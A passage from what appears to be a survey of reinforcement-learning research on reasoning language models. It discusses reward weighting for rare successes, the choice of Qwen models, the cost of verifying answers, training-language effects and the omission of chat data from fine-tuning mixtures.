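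One proposed method gives correct rollouts a fixed weight, so that a rare success no longer counts for more, and reportedly improves results on search tasks and multiple-choice mathematics. It reduces the influence of lucky successes but does not identify them, and it still rewards efficient and wasteful searches equally.

Both groups used Qwen models. Two papers are too few to estimate Qwen's share of this work, but they show no sign of a move away from Qwen. Taylor said in the Interconnects interview that Qwen was the natural choice for a new reasoning paper and that its models were fairly good at calling tools. Nathan Lambert, the interviewer, thought tool use favoured companies with closed models, because a model works best with the tools it trained on.

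Budget was probably the largest obstacle here. ALFWorld reports success automatically, so checking is easy once someone has built the environment. Checking is also an obstacle for open-ended research tasks, which need a judge model or a rubric.

### Other languages and ordinary conversation

There is little evidence on how the training language affects results. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Chinese and English versions of the task and found that the Chinese-trained ones did consistently worse. Both languages have plenty of text online, so the result is weak evidence about languages that have little. Checking answers was hardly an obstacle to using other languages, because a whole-number answer is the same in any language. English problem sets and benchmarks were already available, and the base model's weaker knowledge of other languages may have added to the gap, though both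 explanations are inferences.

Few groups mixed reasoning with ordinary chat data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, including writing and role-playing. Of the nine fine-tuning datasets that Zhang and colleagues compared, only DeepSeek's and one called AM contained chat data. Huan and colleagues found a 27-point loss on IFEval after imitation training on mathematics, which suggests that leaving out chat data could be harmful, but they did not test whether adding it would have prevented the loss.

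Guru's mixture leaves the question open, because a program or a small judge model can check the answers in all six of its subjects. Teams could add chat examples to fine-tuning data without any checker, so convention and the focus on mathematics scores probably explain why those examples are missing. Reinforcement learning on conversation is harder because it needs a judge or a trained reward model.
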